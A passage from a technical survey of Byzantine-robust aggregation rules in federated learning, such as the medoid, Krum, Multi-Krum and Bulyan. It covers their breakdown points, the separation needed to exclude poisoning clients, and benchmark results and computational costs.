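The guarantee weakens quickly as the malicious share approaches half. Cambus and colleagues construct a case with n = 2f + 1 in which the medoid is more than two radii from the centre. Colluders who all send the same vector can move the medoid much farther. Suppose n = 9 and f = 4, and the five honest vectors are all 1 apart. Four identical malicious vectors at a distance of almost 4 from every honest vector would still have the lowest scores, so the medoid would be about 6.2 radii from the centre.

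### The breakdown point

Statisticians measure this kind of robustness by the breakdown point, the smallest fraction of inputs that an attacker must replace to move the result arbitrarily far. The generalised median is the point in a space with the smallest summed distance to the inputs. Nienkötter, Vega-Pons and Jiang (2025) prove in *Robustness of Generalized Median Computation for Consensus Learning in Arbitrary Spaces* that its breakdown point for n inputs is at least ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋/n, so with ten inputs an attacker must replace at least five. The proof applies to any metric, a distance that obeys the triangle inequality among other rules. For squared Euclidean distances, the breakdown point falls to 1/n because the generalised median is then the mean.

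These results do not directly cover the medoid, which has to be one of the inputs. Under squared distances, this restriction means that the medoid breaks down with two malicious clients rather than one, because a lone malicious client can move the mean but cannot place itself on it. For unsquared distances, *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* (Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann, 2020) proves a breakdown point of ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋/n for a family of rules that includes the medoid.

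The Soft Medoid, developed by Geisler and colleagues, averages all the inputs, giving each a weight proportional to exp(−Tᵢ/τ), where the temperature τ controls how sharply the weight falls as the score Tᵢ rises. A temperature near zero selects the medoid and a very high one approaches the plain average, but the breakdown point is the same at every finite temperature. In the example with malicious clients at 16.67 and 100, τ = 1 gives 0.44, and the client at 16.67 has a weight of about 10⁻²¹. The rule was designed to combine information from neighbouring nodes in graph neural networks, but the calculation would be the same for client parameters. It would replace the fixed number m with gradual weights.

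Nienkötter and colleagues also give a limit on how far outliers can move the generalised median. If an attacker adds k points to N honest ones, with k < N, the median moves by at most 2/(N − k) times the sum of the honest points' distances from their own median. In the seven-client example, that sum is 3, so two malicious clients can move the median by at most 2, wherever they place their points. In both rounds, they moved it from 0 to 0.5.

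This protection disappears if the server weights each distance by the number of examples a client claims to have. In an example from Nienkötter and colleagues, the numbers 1, 1 and 2 have weights 1, 1 and 3, so the weighted median is 2 and moves with the third number. For a weighted sum, the honest clients need a majority of the total weight. A server that cannot verify dataset sizes should therefore leave the distances unweighted.

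### When does an honest client outrank a malicious one?

A limit on the medoid's position does not determine which client is the medoid or how the clients below it rank. We derive the following condition on the ranking from the triangle inequality. Let Δ be the largest distance between any two honest clients, as in the definition of separation. Suppose f clients are malicious, and let D be the distance between an honest client i and a malicious client a.

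Their scores contain three kinds of terms, apart from the distance D between them, which appears in both.

- There are n − f − 1 other honest clients. Each is at most Δ from i and at least D − Δ from a, so each favours i by at least D − 2Δ.
- There are f − 1 other malicious clients. Each can favour a by at most D.

The difference Tₐ − Tᵢ is therefore at least

(n − f − 1)(D − 2Δ) − (f − 1)D = (n − 2f)D − 2(n − f − 1)Δ

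This is positive, and the honest client ranks ahead, whenever

D > 2(n − f − 1)Δ/(n − 2f)

With ten clients, two of them malicious (f = 2), the threshold is 2.33Δ. If the distance between every honest client and every malicious one exceeds this threshold, all eight honest clients rank ahead of both malicious ones, and the server can safely keep up to eight clients.

No smaller threshold would work for every arrangement. Suppose one honest client is at 0 and seven are at 1, so Δ = 1, and the malicious clients are at 2.2 and 100. The honest client at 0 has a score of 109.2, while the malicious client at 2.2 has 108.4 and outranks it. The seven clients at 1 each have a score of 101.2, so the malicious client comes eighth. A server that keeps eight clients admits it and rejects the honest client at 0. Keeping only seven would exclude both malicious clients, but also the honest client at 0.

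To rank first, a malicious client has to be closer than this. A similar calculation, also derived here, compares its score with the average score of the honest clients. Let E be its average distance from them and M the average distance between two honest clients. The malicious client's distances to the honest clients add up to (n − f)E. An average honest client has a total of (n − f − 1)M to its honest peers, plus E to this malicious client. Each of the other f − 1 malicious clients can give the malicious client an advantage of at most E. It can therefore rank first only if

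E ≤ (n − f − 1)M/(n − 2f)

For n = 10, the three limits depend on f as follows.

| Malicious clients, f | Farthest possible medoid from the centre, in radii | Distance beyond which an honest client always outranks a malicious one | Largest average distance at which a malicious client can rank first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 2Δ | M |
| 2 | 4.33 | 2.33Δ | 1.17M |
| 3 | 6 | 3Δ | 1.5M |
| 4 | 11 | 5Δ | 2.5M |

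The limit on E also improves on the figure of 4.33 radii. Eight points in a ball of radius r are at most 1.51r apart on average, so a malicious medoid is at most 1.76r from the honest clients on average and at most 2.76r from the centre of the ball.

Colluders can reach the limits in the last column by sending identical vectors. Suppose eight honest clients are all at distance 1 from each other, which is close to what independent noise produces in many dimensions, and two malicious clients send the same vector, at distance 1.1 from every honest client. Each malicious client scores 8 × 1.1 = 8.8, because its distance from its partner is zero, while each honest client scores 7 + 2 × 1.1 = 9.2. The malicious clients therefore take the first two places, even though they are farther from the honest clients than the honest clients are from each other.

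Squared distances correctly rank the honest clients ahead in this case, with a score of 9.42 against 9.68 for the malicious ones. Squaring also lowers the largest distance at which identical colluders can win from 1.17 to 1.08, the square root of 7/6. Plain distances are therefore slightly weaker against nearby colluders, but they limit the damage from distant ones, which squared distances do not.

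In the noise model, a lone malicious client with a fixed update must be within about s of the common direction g to rank first. With plain distances and ten clients, two malicious clients sending identical updates can rank first at up to 1.31s from g, three at up to 1.87s, and four at up to 3.39s.

A medoid can therefore satisfy every guarantee in this section and still be malicious. The breakdown point concerns attacks that move the result arbitrarily far, and Geisler and colleagues acknowledge that real attacks on their graph networks are bounded. A backdoor that changes few parameters may succeed without moving the result far.

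### Euclidean, Manhattan or cosine distance

The limits above hold for any metric because their proofs use only the triangle inequality. A server can therefore replace Euclidean distance with Manhattan distance and keep the same formulas, as long as it also measures r, Δ and M in Manhattan distance. The exception is the improved figure of 2.76 radii, whose proof also uses Euclidean geometry.

Euclidean and Manhattan distance respond differently to how a change is spread across the parameters. A change of 1 in a single parameter and a change of 0.001 in each of a million parameters both have a Euclidean length of 1, but their Manhattan lengths are 1 and 1,000. Manhattan distance is therefore more sensitive to an attacker who keeps the Euclidean length small by spreading the change over many parameters, and relatively less sensitive to one who changes only a few.

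Huang and colleagues argue that no single metric can identify every backdoor. For example, an attacker can evade Euclidean distance by limiting the length of an update, while cosine similarity detects differences in direction. Their method computes three numbers for each client: the Manhattan distance, the Euclidean distance, and the cosine of the angle between the client's parameters and the global model's. For each number, the server sums the absolute differences between that client's value and every other client's. It then combines the three sums, using their covariance matrix to adjust for differences in scale and correlations, and averages a chosen fraction of the clients.

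This method also sums over all clients, but its scores are not total distances because it compares three summary numbers per client instead of the full parameter vectors. Suppose an honest client sends an update u that is perpendicular to the global parameter vector. If a malicious client sends −u, its update has the same Manhattan length, Euclidean length and cosine, so all three differences are zero even though the full parameter vectors are 2‖u‖ apart. Combining metrics may catch attacks that one metric misses, but reducing each client to three numbers gives attackers new ways to avoid detection.

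Cosine distance is 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between two updates. It ignores their lengths, so an attacker could multiply an update by 1,000 without changing its score. García-Márquez and colleagues therefore combine cosine distance with clipping, which shortens any update longer than the median. If most clients are honest, the median length lies within the range of honest lengths.

Cosine distance is not a metric because it can violate the triangle inequality. For example, three updates in directions 0°, 45° and 90° have cosine distances of 0.29 between neighbours and 1 between the outer two. If the server first scales every update to length 1, the squared Euclidean distance between two updates at angle θ is 2(1 − cos θ). A client's summed cosine distance is therefore half its summed squared Euclidean distance, and the client with the lowest sum has the scaled update closest to the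 mean of all the scaled updates.

Every scaled update has length 1, which limits the damage from distant helpers here, but colluders that send identical updates can still win. Suppose there are ten clients and f = 2, every pair of honest updates has cosine ρ, and the two malicious clients send the same update, perpendicular to all the honest ones. The malicious clients then rank first if ρ is less than 1/7. Honest updates can easily be this dissimilar late in training, when noise dominates their common direction. To ignore length but keep the guarantees for plain distances, the server can sum the angles θ themselves or the unsquared distances between scaled updates, since both obey the triangle inequality.

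García-Márquez and colleagues also apply the selection rule to each layer separately. A layer with many parameters usually contributes most of the total distance, regardless of its importance to the model's predictions. In one of their networks, the first dense layer has about ten times as many parameters as the second convolutional layer. In image-classification experiments that include attacks, they report accuracy gains of up to 16% from combining layerwise selection with cosine distance and clipping. But layerwise selection with m = 1 can take each layer from a different client, so a malicious client that ranks badly over the whole network may still supply a layer.

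## What changes when only the nearest clients are counted?

Colluders can win a ranking by total squared distance because every score includes the distance to the most remote client. Blanchard and colleagues instead propose Krum, which adds up only each client's distances to its nearest peers. A remote colluder then has almost no effect on the ranking, and a malicious client can win only by being close to honest ones. How close it must be depends on how many peers the server counts, which in turn depends on f, the assumed number of malicious clients.

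### Krum's score

A client's nearest-neighbour score is the sum of its squared distances to the n − f − 2 closest other clients. The server uses only the vector from the client with the lowest score. With ten clients and f = 2, each score includes the six closest other clients and leaves out the three farthest.

The list of nearest clients must be short enough for an honest client to fill with honest peers. Otherwise, malicious clients could raise its score by moving away. An honest client has n − f − 1 honest peers, so a list of n − f − 2 leaves one to spare. The list must also be long enough that a malicious client cannot fill it with colluders. A malicious client has at most f − 1 colluders, so at least n − 2f − 1 places on its list go to honest clients. That number is positive when n > 2f + 1. Blanchard and colleagues require n > 2f + 2 because their proof allows every list to contain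 f malicious clients. Under their condition, f can be at most 3 with ten clients.

In the example with seven clients on a line, f = 2, so each client's score is the sum of squared distances to its three nearest clients. When the malicious clients send 16.67 and 100, the client at 0 is scored against −0.5, 0.5 and 1, which gives 0.25 + 0.25 + 1 = 1.5. The clients at −0.5 and 0.5 get the same score, and Krum breaks such ties by client number. The malicious client at 16.67 is scored against 1, 0.5 and 0, and gets about 785. Moving the other malicious client from 100 to a million changes only that client's score. If both malicious clients send 16.67, each still has two honest clients among its three nearest and scores about 507.

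### Krum's resilience proof

Blanchard and colleagues' proof uses the noise model described earlier, with g as the true gradient and s² as the total variance of an honest vector. A rule is resilient if its expected result E[F] satisfies

⟨E[F], g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α)‖g‖² > 0

for some angle α below 90°, so that the average step reduces the error. A second condition limits the size of the result, so that rare, very large steps cannot prevent convergence.

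The proof measures how far the winner can be from the honest clients on its list.

- If the winner is honest, the noise model applies: two honest vectors have an expected squared distance of 2s².
- If the winner is malicious, its score is no higher than any honest client's. Its squared distances to the honest clients on its list therefore add up to no more than an honest client's whole score.
- An honest client's list may include malicious peers. But it leaves out f + 1 clients, at least one of whom is honest, and every malicious peer on the list is at least as close as that one.

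Distances between honest clients therefore limit every term. Adding them up gives ‖E[F] − g‖ ≤ ηs, where

η² = 2(n − f + (f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1)) / (n − 2f − 2))

Krum is resilient if ηs < ‖g‖, meaning the gradient must be more than η times as long as the typical noise. η is 6 for ten clients with f = 2, and about 36 for 100 clients with f = 20. Larger batches reduce s, but the gradient shrinks as training converges, so the condition eventually fails. Blanchard and colleagues therefore prove only that training reaches a region where the gradient's length is at most about ηs.

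The proof does not cover honest clients with unusual data, because it assumes that all honest vectors come from the same distribution. It also has a gap in treating the average of the honest clients on the winner's list as if its expected value were g. That holds for a fixed set of clients, but the vectors determine who is on this list, and a malicious winner on one side of g tends to have neighbours on that side.

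### A bound that needs no probabilities

A later definition of robustness avoids this problem. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, call a rule F (f, κ)-robust if, for any n vectors and every subset S of n − f of them,

‖F − x̄‖² ≤ κ × (average of ‖xᵢ − x̄‖² over the vectors in S)

where x̄ is the mean of S. The squared error is thus at most κ times the variance of the honest vectors. The inequality has to hold for every subset because the server does not know which one is honest. No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f), which is 1/3 for ten clients and f = 2.

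For Krum, Allouah and colleagues prove

κ = 6(1 + f/(n − 2f))

which is 8 in the same case. Let V be the sum of the honest vectors' squared distances from their mean. An honest client's squared distances to all honest clients add up to 2V on average, so the winner's score is at most 2V. For each honest vector x on the winner's list, the winner's squared distance from the mean is at most twice its squared distance from x plus twice the squared distance of x from the mean. Adding this up over at least n − 2f honest vectors gives

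(n − 2f) × ‖winner − x̄‖² ≤ 2 × 2V + 2V = 6V

and dividing by n − 2f gives the stated κ, since V is n − f times the variance.

This version of Krum leaves out the f farthest clients rather than the f + 1 farthest, and it works whenever f < n/2. With the original count, the last step uses n − 2f − 1 instead of n − 2f, and κ rises from 8 to 9.6. In the same case, the trimmed mean has a κ of 2.67, which approaches zero as f approaches zero. Krum's κ never falls below 6 because the rule returns a single client's vector, including its noise.

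The bound also closes the gap in the earlier proof. The mean of all honest vectors does have expected value g, so E[F] is at most √κ × s from g. With the original count, this gives 3.1s for ten clients and f = 2, and 2.9s for 100 clients and f = 20, compared with 6s and 36s using Blanchard and colleagues' factor. Their factor grows in proportion to n when the malicious share is fixed. They left open whether it could be smaller, and by this argument it can be.

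### Keeping more than one client

Krum keeps one client's vector and discards the other n − 1. Multi-Krum averages m vectors, which the server can choose in two ways. It can score all the clients once and keep the m with the lowest scores, or it can select one client at a time, rescoring the rest after each selection. Blanchard and colleagues require n − m > 2f + 2 for the second method, which limits m to 3 for ten clients and f = 2.

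Tijani and colleagues point out that the conference version of the Krum paper uses the single sort, while the extended version uses repeated selection. The proof is only a sketch, and it covers only repeated selection with "large enough" n. It requires η to grow with n, so that the first pass is the hardest. This fails with ten clients and f = 2, because η is 6 in the first pass but 6.3 in the third, when eight clients remain. The sketch also treats the remaining vectors as a new independent sample, although the server has just removed one of the most central vectors.

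A small extension of Allouah and colleagues' argument covers the single sort, whose resilience Blanchard and colleagues left open. Of the n − f honest scores, at least n − f − m + 1 are no lower than the m-th lowest score overall. That score is therefore at most the sum of the honest scores divided by n − f − m + 1. The rest of the proof goes through, with

κ = (2(n − f)/(n − 2f − 1)) × (2(n − f)/(n − f − m + 1) + 1)

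With ten clients and f = 2, κ is 11.7 if the server keeps three clients and 54.4 if it keeps eight. The guarantee is much weaker with eight because it covers the case where one honest client is far from the rest and a malicious client could outrank it.

### How much separation is enough?

The bounds so far limit the damage from a malicious winner. Tijani and colleagues prove when there won't be one. They assume a γ-separable round: honest clients are at most Δ apart, and every honest-malicious distance is at least (1 + γ)Δ. If the server admits m clients by repeated selection, its last pass scores n′ = n − m + 1 clients. Provided n′ > 2f + 1, every admitted client is honest if

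(1 + γ)² > (n′ − f − 2)/(n′ − 2f − 1)

To prove it, consider a pass that scores r clients, with all f malicious ones still in the pool.

1. An honest client can fill its r − f − 2 places with honest peers, so it scores at most (r − f − 2)Δ².
2. A malicious client has at most f − 1 colluders. They may all be at distance zero, but at least r − 2f − 1 places go to honest clients, so it scores at least (r − 2f − 1)(1 + γ)²Δ².
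3. The ratio of the two counts is 1 + (f − 1)/(r − 2f − 1), which does not fall as the pool gets smaller. A γ that is large enough for the last pass is therefore large enough for every pass.

Each pass then selects an honest client and leaves the malicious ones for the next pass. The proof does not depend on how the honest vectors are distributed.

With ten clients, f = 2 and one client kept, the ratio is 6/5, so a γ above 0.10 is enough. Keeping three clients by repeated selection requires a γ of 0.16. Sorting the clients once requires less, because at γ = 0.10 every honest client already scores lower than every malicious one in the first pass, so the sort can keep all eight honest clients.

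Ranking by plain total distance needs a larger margin. If the server keeps one client, colluders can rank first at up to 1.17 times the average honest distance, which corresponds to a γ of 0.17. Ranking all eight honest clients ahead of the malicious ones requires a γ above 1/3. The threshold of 2.33Δ in the previous section assumed a minimum distance for only one honest-malicious pair, whereas separation sets a minimum for every such pair. At exactly 1/3, a tie is possible. For example, with one honest client at 0, seven at 1 and malicious clients at 2.33 and 100, the clients at 0 and 2.33 have equal totals.

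Minimum-diameter averaging requires the least separation of all. It averages the subset of n − f clients with the smallest diameter, which is the largest distance between two members. Any subset of that size that includes a malicious client also includes an honest one, so its diameter is at least (1 + γ)Δ. The all-honest subset has a diameter of at most Δ, so the rule selects it for any positive γ.

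| Rule, for ten clients and f = 2 | Clients kept | γ that suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum-diameter averaging | 8 | Any positive value |
| Nearest-neighbour score, single sort | 1 to 8 | 0.10 |
| Nearest-neighbour score, repeated selection | 3 | 0.16 |
| Plain total distance | 1 | 0.17 |
| Plain total distance | 8 | 0.34 |
| Squared total distance | 1 | None |

Blanchard and colleagues reject minimum-diameter averaging because the computation it requires grows exponentially. For 100 clients and f = 20, it must examine about 5 × 10²⁰ subsets, while Krum needs only 4,950 distances. For ten clients and f = 2, however, it must examine only 45 subsets, so the objection does not apply to the similarly small rounds in many experiments.

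Colluders just inside a small margin of 0.10 can still rank first. In the noise model, two malicious clients that send the same vector rank first under Krum if that vector is within 1.18s of g, compared with 1.31s under plain total distance.

### Bulyan's second stage

Krum accepts or rejects whole vectors, so an update it accepts can still contain an extreme value in a single parameter. If the noise in each of the d parameters has standard deviation σ, an honest update is about σ√d from g. A malicious client can send g with one parameter shifted by almost σ√d and still be slightly closer to the honest clients than they are to each other. In the classifier with 1,663,370 parameters, that shift is about 1,290 standard deviations, far beyond anything an honest client would send for that parameter.

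Bulyan, which El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault introduced in 2018, adds a second stage that removes such values. As Tijani and colleagues describe it, the server first selects θ clients by repeated Krum. Then, for each parameter, it finds the median of the θ values and averages the θ − 2f values nearest the median. Suppose f = 2 and six selected clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1,290 for some parameter. The median is 1.15, and the server averages 1.1 and 1.2. As long as most of the selected clients are honest, the median lies within the honest range, and no averaged value is farther from the median than the farthest honest value.

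The second stage must also handle malicious clients that get through the first. The published rule sets θ = n − 2f, so the last pass scores only 2f + 1 clients and counts f − 1 peers for each. If all f malicious clients are still in the pool and send identical vectors, the peers counted for each can all be malicious, giving it a score of zero. Tijani and colleagues therefore stop selecting two clients earlier, at θ = n − 2f − 2. They need at least 4f + 4 clients (twelve for f = 2) to have two values left to average for each parameter. Their separation lemma covers only the first stage.

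### Setting f too low or too high

Krum cannot compute a score without f, and the server can only estimate it. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, studied the effects of setting f above or below b, the actual number of malicious clients.

If f is too low, there may be no protection. Chen and colleagues prove that for every positive f, some (f, κ)-robust rule has no finite κ once b exceeds f, and that training with such a rule can diverge. Their example is the trimmed mean. With f = 1, if two clients send a million for some parameter, the rule discards one of these values and includes the other in the average. The theorem does not show that every rule fails this way.

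Krum tolerates a slightly low estimate of the number of malicious clients. The spare honest peer makes up for one unexpected malicious client. With two, the winner still cannot be arbitrarily far from the honest clients as long as they are in the majority, but with three it can. Suppose n = 10, f = 1 and b = 4, so each client's score is the sum of squared distances to its seven nearest peers. Six honest clients send values very close to 0, three malicious clients send 300 and the fourth sends 50. An honest client has only five honest peers, so it also counts the client at 50 and one at 300, and scores about 50² + 300² = 92,500. The client at 50 counts the six honest clients and one at 300, and wins with a score of about 6 × 50² + 250² = 77,500. It would still win if every malicious value were multiplied by 1,000.

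Estimates this low are a practical concern when the server draws clients at random. If a quarter of a population of 100 is malicious, about 21% of draws of ten contain four or more malicious clients. Even f = 3, the highest value Krum allows for ten clients, is then too low. In about 7% of draws, at least half the clients are malicious, and no value of f would help.

Setting f too high is safer but reduces accuracy. A rule designed for f malicious clients also works when there are fewer, but Chen and colleagues prove that its κ is then at least f/(n − b − f). Suppose that all ten clients are honest and f = 4. Six clients send 0, and the other four, whose data differ, send 1. The rule has to return 0, since the four might be malicious and the other six agree exactly. The correct mean is 0.4. For Krum with the larger count, Chen and colleagues give

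κ = 6(n − b)/(n − b − f)

With ten clients, two of them malicious, this rises from 8 at f = 2 to 12 at f = 4. (They print Krum's score without the squares, but Allouah and colleagues' proof gives the same formula for squared distances.)

The experiments used the trimmed mean on CIFAR-10 with 16 clients, four of which sent random noise. When the clients had similar data, accuracy was 25.7% with f, the assumed number of malicious clients, set to 3, 75.8% with the correct f = 4, and 74.0% with f = 7. Underestimating f by one did far more harm than overestimating it by three. But under severe label skew, raising f from 4 to 7 lowered accuracy by eleven percentage points, so overestimating f does little harm only when honest clients have similar data.

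### Filtering short summary vectors

The same kind of filter can protect vectors much shorter than a network's parameters. Kang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction*, apply it after training. Conformal prediction turns a classifier's output into a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Each client runs the model on held-out examples and scores its error on each, for instance as one minus the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. A quantile of all the clients' scores determines how large the sets must be. Malicious clients can shift this quantile by reporting false scores, which makes the sets too small to be reliable or too large to be useful.

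In Kang and colleagues' method, each client sends a histogram of its scores, a vector whose entries add up to one. The server averages each client's unsquared distances to its n − f − 1 nearest peers, sorts once and keeps the n − f clients with the lowest averages. If fewer clients are malicious than honest, the probability that a set contains the correct answer stays close to its target. Apart from a small error in approximating the quantile, the guaranteed gap has two parts:

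- a sampling error that shrinks as one over the square root of the amount of honest calibration data
- a term proportional to the largest difference between honest clients' underlying histograms, multiplied by 1/(1 − τ), where τ is the ratio of malicious to honest clients

With ten clients, the factor 1/(1 − τ) is 1.3 if two are malicious and 3 if four are. The guarantee holds with a chosen high probability and requires the server to know how many examples each client has. When f, the number of malicious clients, is unknown, Kang and colleagues estimate it as the value that makes the observed histograms most likely.

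The guarantee holds even when malicious histograms are not separated from honest ones, because a malicious histogram close enough to pass the filter can shift the quantile only slightly. This reasoning does not apply to network parameters, where a small change can contain a backdoor.

*Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing* extends the protection to training. In each round, clients exchange only M of the model's D parameters, chosen at random, which reduces the expected squared length of a malicious client's random noise to M/D of its full value. If this makes the model more accurate, the honest histograms become more alike, and the guaranteed gap between them and a fixed set of malicious histograms widens. The analysis assumes a linear model and an attacker whose noise does not depend on which parameters the server requests.

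The extension also changes the score, although it presents its filter as following the 2024 method. It adds up distances to the n − f − 1 farthest peers, so distant helpers affect a client's score again. A direct calculation shows that colluders can exploit this once they make up a third of the clients. Suppose six honest histograms are practically identical, three malicious ones are 1.2 away from them, and a fourth malicious one is 0.3 from the honest ones and 0.9 from its helpers. Each score adds five distances. The fourth malicious client scores 3 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.3 = 3.3, while each honest client scores 3 × 1.2 + 0.3 = 3.9. The server would discard the three helpers and one honest client. If it used the nearest peers instead, the fourth malicious client would score 1.5 and the honest ones about zero. The server would then discard all four malicious clients.

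## How well does it work on similar data, and what does it cost?

The previous section derived how far malicious clients must be from honest ones for a ranking to be safe. In an October 2026 preprint, Tijani and colleagues tested whether ordinary data poisoning separates them by that much when all clients have similar data.

### The October 2026 benchmark

Each round uses ten clients from a population of 100, always including two of the 25 malicious ones. Every rule that uses ten clients gets the same ones. Bulyan needs twelve, so its malicious share is 17% instead of 20%.

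The experiments use one network for Fashion-MNIST, with 29,130 parameters, and two for CIFAR-10, with 552,362 and 4,909,002 parameters (the larger is called ResNet-9). Each network is attacked in four ways, with a one-pixel trigger, a nine-pixel trigger, label flipping in four classes and label flipping in one class. Under plain averaging, the attack succeeded on more than 40% of the attacked images in eleven of the twelve configurations. In the twelfth, single-class flipping on ResNet-9, it succeeded on only 29%, so that configuration is a weak test of any defence. A rule "holds" an attack if it keeps the success rate, averaged over the last ten of 100 rounds, below 40%.

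| Rule | Clients kept | Configurations held, of 11 | Attack success | Rounds that admitted a malicious client, of 360 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 1 of 10 | 11 | 6% to 13% | 0 |
| Multi-Krum | 3 of 10 | 11 | 5% to 16% | 0 |
| Bulyan | 6 of 12 | 10 | 5% to 53% | 29 |
| Coordinate-wise median | All | 5 | 11% to 99% | Does not apply |
| Trimmed mean | All | 5 | 14% to 100% | Does not apply |

The 40% threshold is lenient, but Krum and Multi-Krum would also have passed at 20%. The 360 rounds are the last ten rounds of each of the three repeats in all twelve configurations.

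The last two rows are nearly the same test. For each parameter, this trimmed mean averages the middle two of ten values, which is the usual definition of the median. The results still differ by up to nine percentage points, probably because the software's median function returns the lower of the two middle values, as PyTorch's does.

Bulyan failed against the one-pixel trigger on the smaller CIFAR-10 network. The attack's success rate began rising around round 40 and ended above 40% in all three repeats. Bulyan's task is harder because it keeps more clients. By the separation lemma, its sixth choice needs a margin γ of 0.23, compared with 0.10 for Krum and 0.16 for Multi-Krum. If Bulyan selects both malicious clients, they make up a third of the six it keeps, twice their share of the clients drawn. Its second stage then averages the two values nearest the median for each parameter, which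 resembles the coordinate-wise rules that the pixel triggers defeated. The slow climb may also reflect feedback, because once the global model contains a weak backdoor, honest clients start from it too, and the malicious clients need to change less to maintain it.

A separate experiment measured the ranking itself under the nine-pixel trigger. The detection AUC of parameter distance averaged between 0.993 and 1.000. A round with two malicious and eight honest clients has 16 honest-malicious pairs, so an AUC of 0.993 amounts to about eleven wrongly ordered pairs in 100 rounds. These errors did not affect selection in the median run for each network, where the server would never have kept a malicious client.

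These results cover only rounds in which the server knew f exactly and no malicious client tried to stay close to the honest ones. The three repeats share one random seed, so they show only the effect of hardware and software randomness, and the 360 rounds contain at most 120 different draws. Even if these draws were independent, seeing no malicious admissions in 120 of them would be compatible with a true rate of 2.5%.

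### Would total distance have done as well?

Every distance rule in the benchmark uses the nearest-neighbour score. Tijani and colleagues did not test total distance, either plain or squared.

Under the noise model, both would probably have passed. If the two malicious clients are as noisy as honest ones and share the same bias, honest-malicious distances are longer on average than all the others. An honest client has two of these longer distances among its nine, and a malicious client has eight. A malicious client's total distance is therefore larger by six times the difference between a long and a short distance. Its Krum score, which counts only the six nearest peers, is larger by five times that difference. Squared total distance would do equally well here, even though two colluders can make it select any parameters they like, so a good result on this benchmark is weak evidence that a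 rule withstands collusion.

The closest experimental evidence comes from *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning*, which tested the geometric median, the vector with the smallest summed distance to all uploads. Five of the 20 clients were malicious, and all 20 had similar CIFAR-10 data.

| Behaviour of malicious clients | Plain averaging | Krum | Geometric median |
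|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 80.2% | 72.0% | 72.9% |
| Add random noise to their updates | 10.0% | 71.9% | 71.9% |
| Send the honest average times −100 | 10.0% | 72.3% | 69.8% |
| Flip all labels | 69.5% | 72.2% | 73.7% |
| Train to increase the error | 10.0% | 70.4% | 10.0% |

The geometric median withstood most of these attacks, but it failed completely when malicious clients trained to increase the error. The next section covers the separate problem of updates that are small and close to the honest ones.

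Without an attack, the geometric median lowered accuracy by seven points, nearly as much as Krum. This is surprising because, if honest updates are all about equally far apart, their geometric median is close to their mean and should be almost as accurate. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the two rules reached 95.24% and 95.23%, compared with 98.13% for plain averaging. The study suggests that such rules tend to select a single update close to the others. If its algorithm did settle on one client's update, these results describe the medoid, the client ranked first by total distance.

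### Accuracy lost by discarding clients

The October 2026 benchmark has no attack-free runs, but plain averaging under the one-pixel trigger is a reasonable reference for clean accuracy because pixel triggers barely affect accuracy on ordinary images. The last two rows below show results for selecting clients by comparing model outputs instead of parameters (explained at the end of this section).

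| Rule | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10, smaller network | CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 89.9% | 82.0% | 82.8% |
| Multi-Krum, 3 clients | 89.0% | 77.4% | 77.2% |
| Krum, 1 client | 87.6% | 71.4% | 70.7% |
| Multi-Krum on outputs, 3 clients | 89.3% | 81.1% | 81.1% |
| Krum on outputs, 1 client | 88.1% | 76.9% | 74.9% |

Part of the loss comes from averaging fewer clients, which leaves more of each client's noise in the global model. But the versions that compare outputs keep the same number of clients and lose much less. On the smaller CIFAR-10 network, they cut Krum's loss from 10.6 points to 5.2 and Multi-Krum's from 4.7 to 0.9. Ranking by parameter distance must therefore select clients whose models are worse than those of other honest clients. This may be because clients whose parameters changed least in training lie nearest the centre, so the ranking favours those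 that learned least.

Discarding clients improves clean accuracy when the attack lowers it. On the smaller CIFAR-10 network, flipping labels in four classes reduced accuracy to 60.1% with plain averaging, compared with 71.9% with Krum and 76.7% with Multi-Krum.

*DP2Guard* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 50 clients with similar CIFAR-10 data, where malicious clients flipped 30% of their labels. As the share of malicious clients rose from 10% to 40%, accuracy fell from 65.0% to 50.3% with plain averaging, but only from 71.0% to 67.0% with Multi-Krum. These figures need some caution because Multi-Krum's reported accuracies under two other attacks are identical to the last digit at three of the four malicious shares, which is unusual for separate training runs.

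### The cost of comparing every pair

With n clients and d parameters, the server compares n(n − 1)/2 pairs of clients. Each comparison takes about 3d operations, because every parameter needs a subtraction, a multiplication and an addition. The total computation grows as n²d, and sorting the scores adds almost nothing to it.

For a model with 7 billion parameters, comparing ten clients takes 45 × 3 × 7 billion, or about 0.95 trillion, operations. Comparing a hundred takes about 104 trillion. One client that trains on a million tokens (words or parts of words) performs about 400 times as many operations as the hundred-client comparison, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each token. Storage is a bigger problem than arithmetic, because a hundred such models take up 2.8 terabytes at four bytes per parameter. The server can load the same million parameters from every client,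 add their contribution to all 4,950 running sums, and then move on to the next million, so that it reads each number only once.

Selection takes little time for the networks in the benchmark. Tijani and colleagues timed Krum's selection among ten clients at 0.058 seconds for the smallest network and 0.242 seconds for ResNet-9, which takes a client 24 seconds to train. Krum took this little time even though their program computes every distance twice.

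Inner products give the same distances faster:

‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖² = ‖uᵢ‖² + ‖uⱼ‖² − 2⟨uᵢ, uⱼ⟩

The server computes each client's squared length once and gets all the inner products from one matrix multiplication. This saves about a third of the operations and suits graphics processors, which are built for matrix multiplication, but the number of operations still grows as n²d. The server should apply the formula to updates rather than full parameters, because updates are the same distance apart but much shorter, which reduces rounding errors. For example, if two parameter vectors have length 100 and lie 0.01 apart, their squared lengths are 10,000, and four-byte numbers of that size carry rounding errors of up to about 0.0005, which is more than the squared distance of 0.0001.

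Summing squared distances saves more computation because it ranks clients by their distance from the plain average, so the server needs only n distances instead of n(n − 1)/2. This shortcut doesn't work for unsquared distances, so it is available only with the squared score, which two colluders can defeat.

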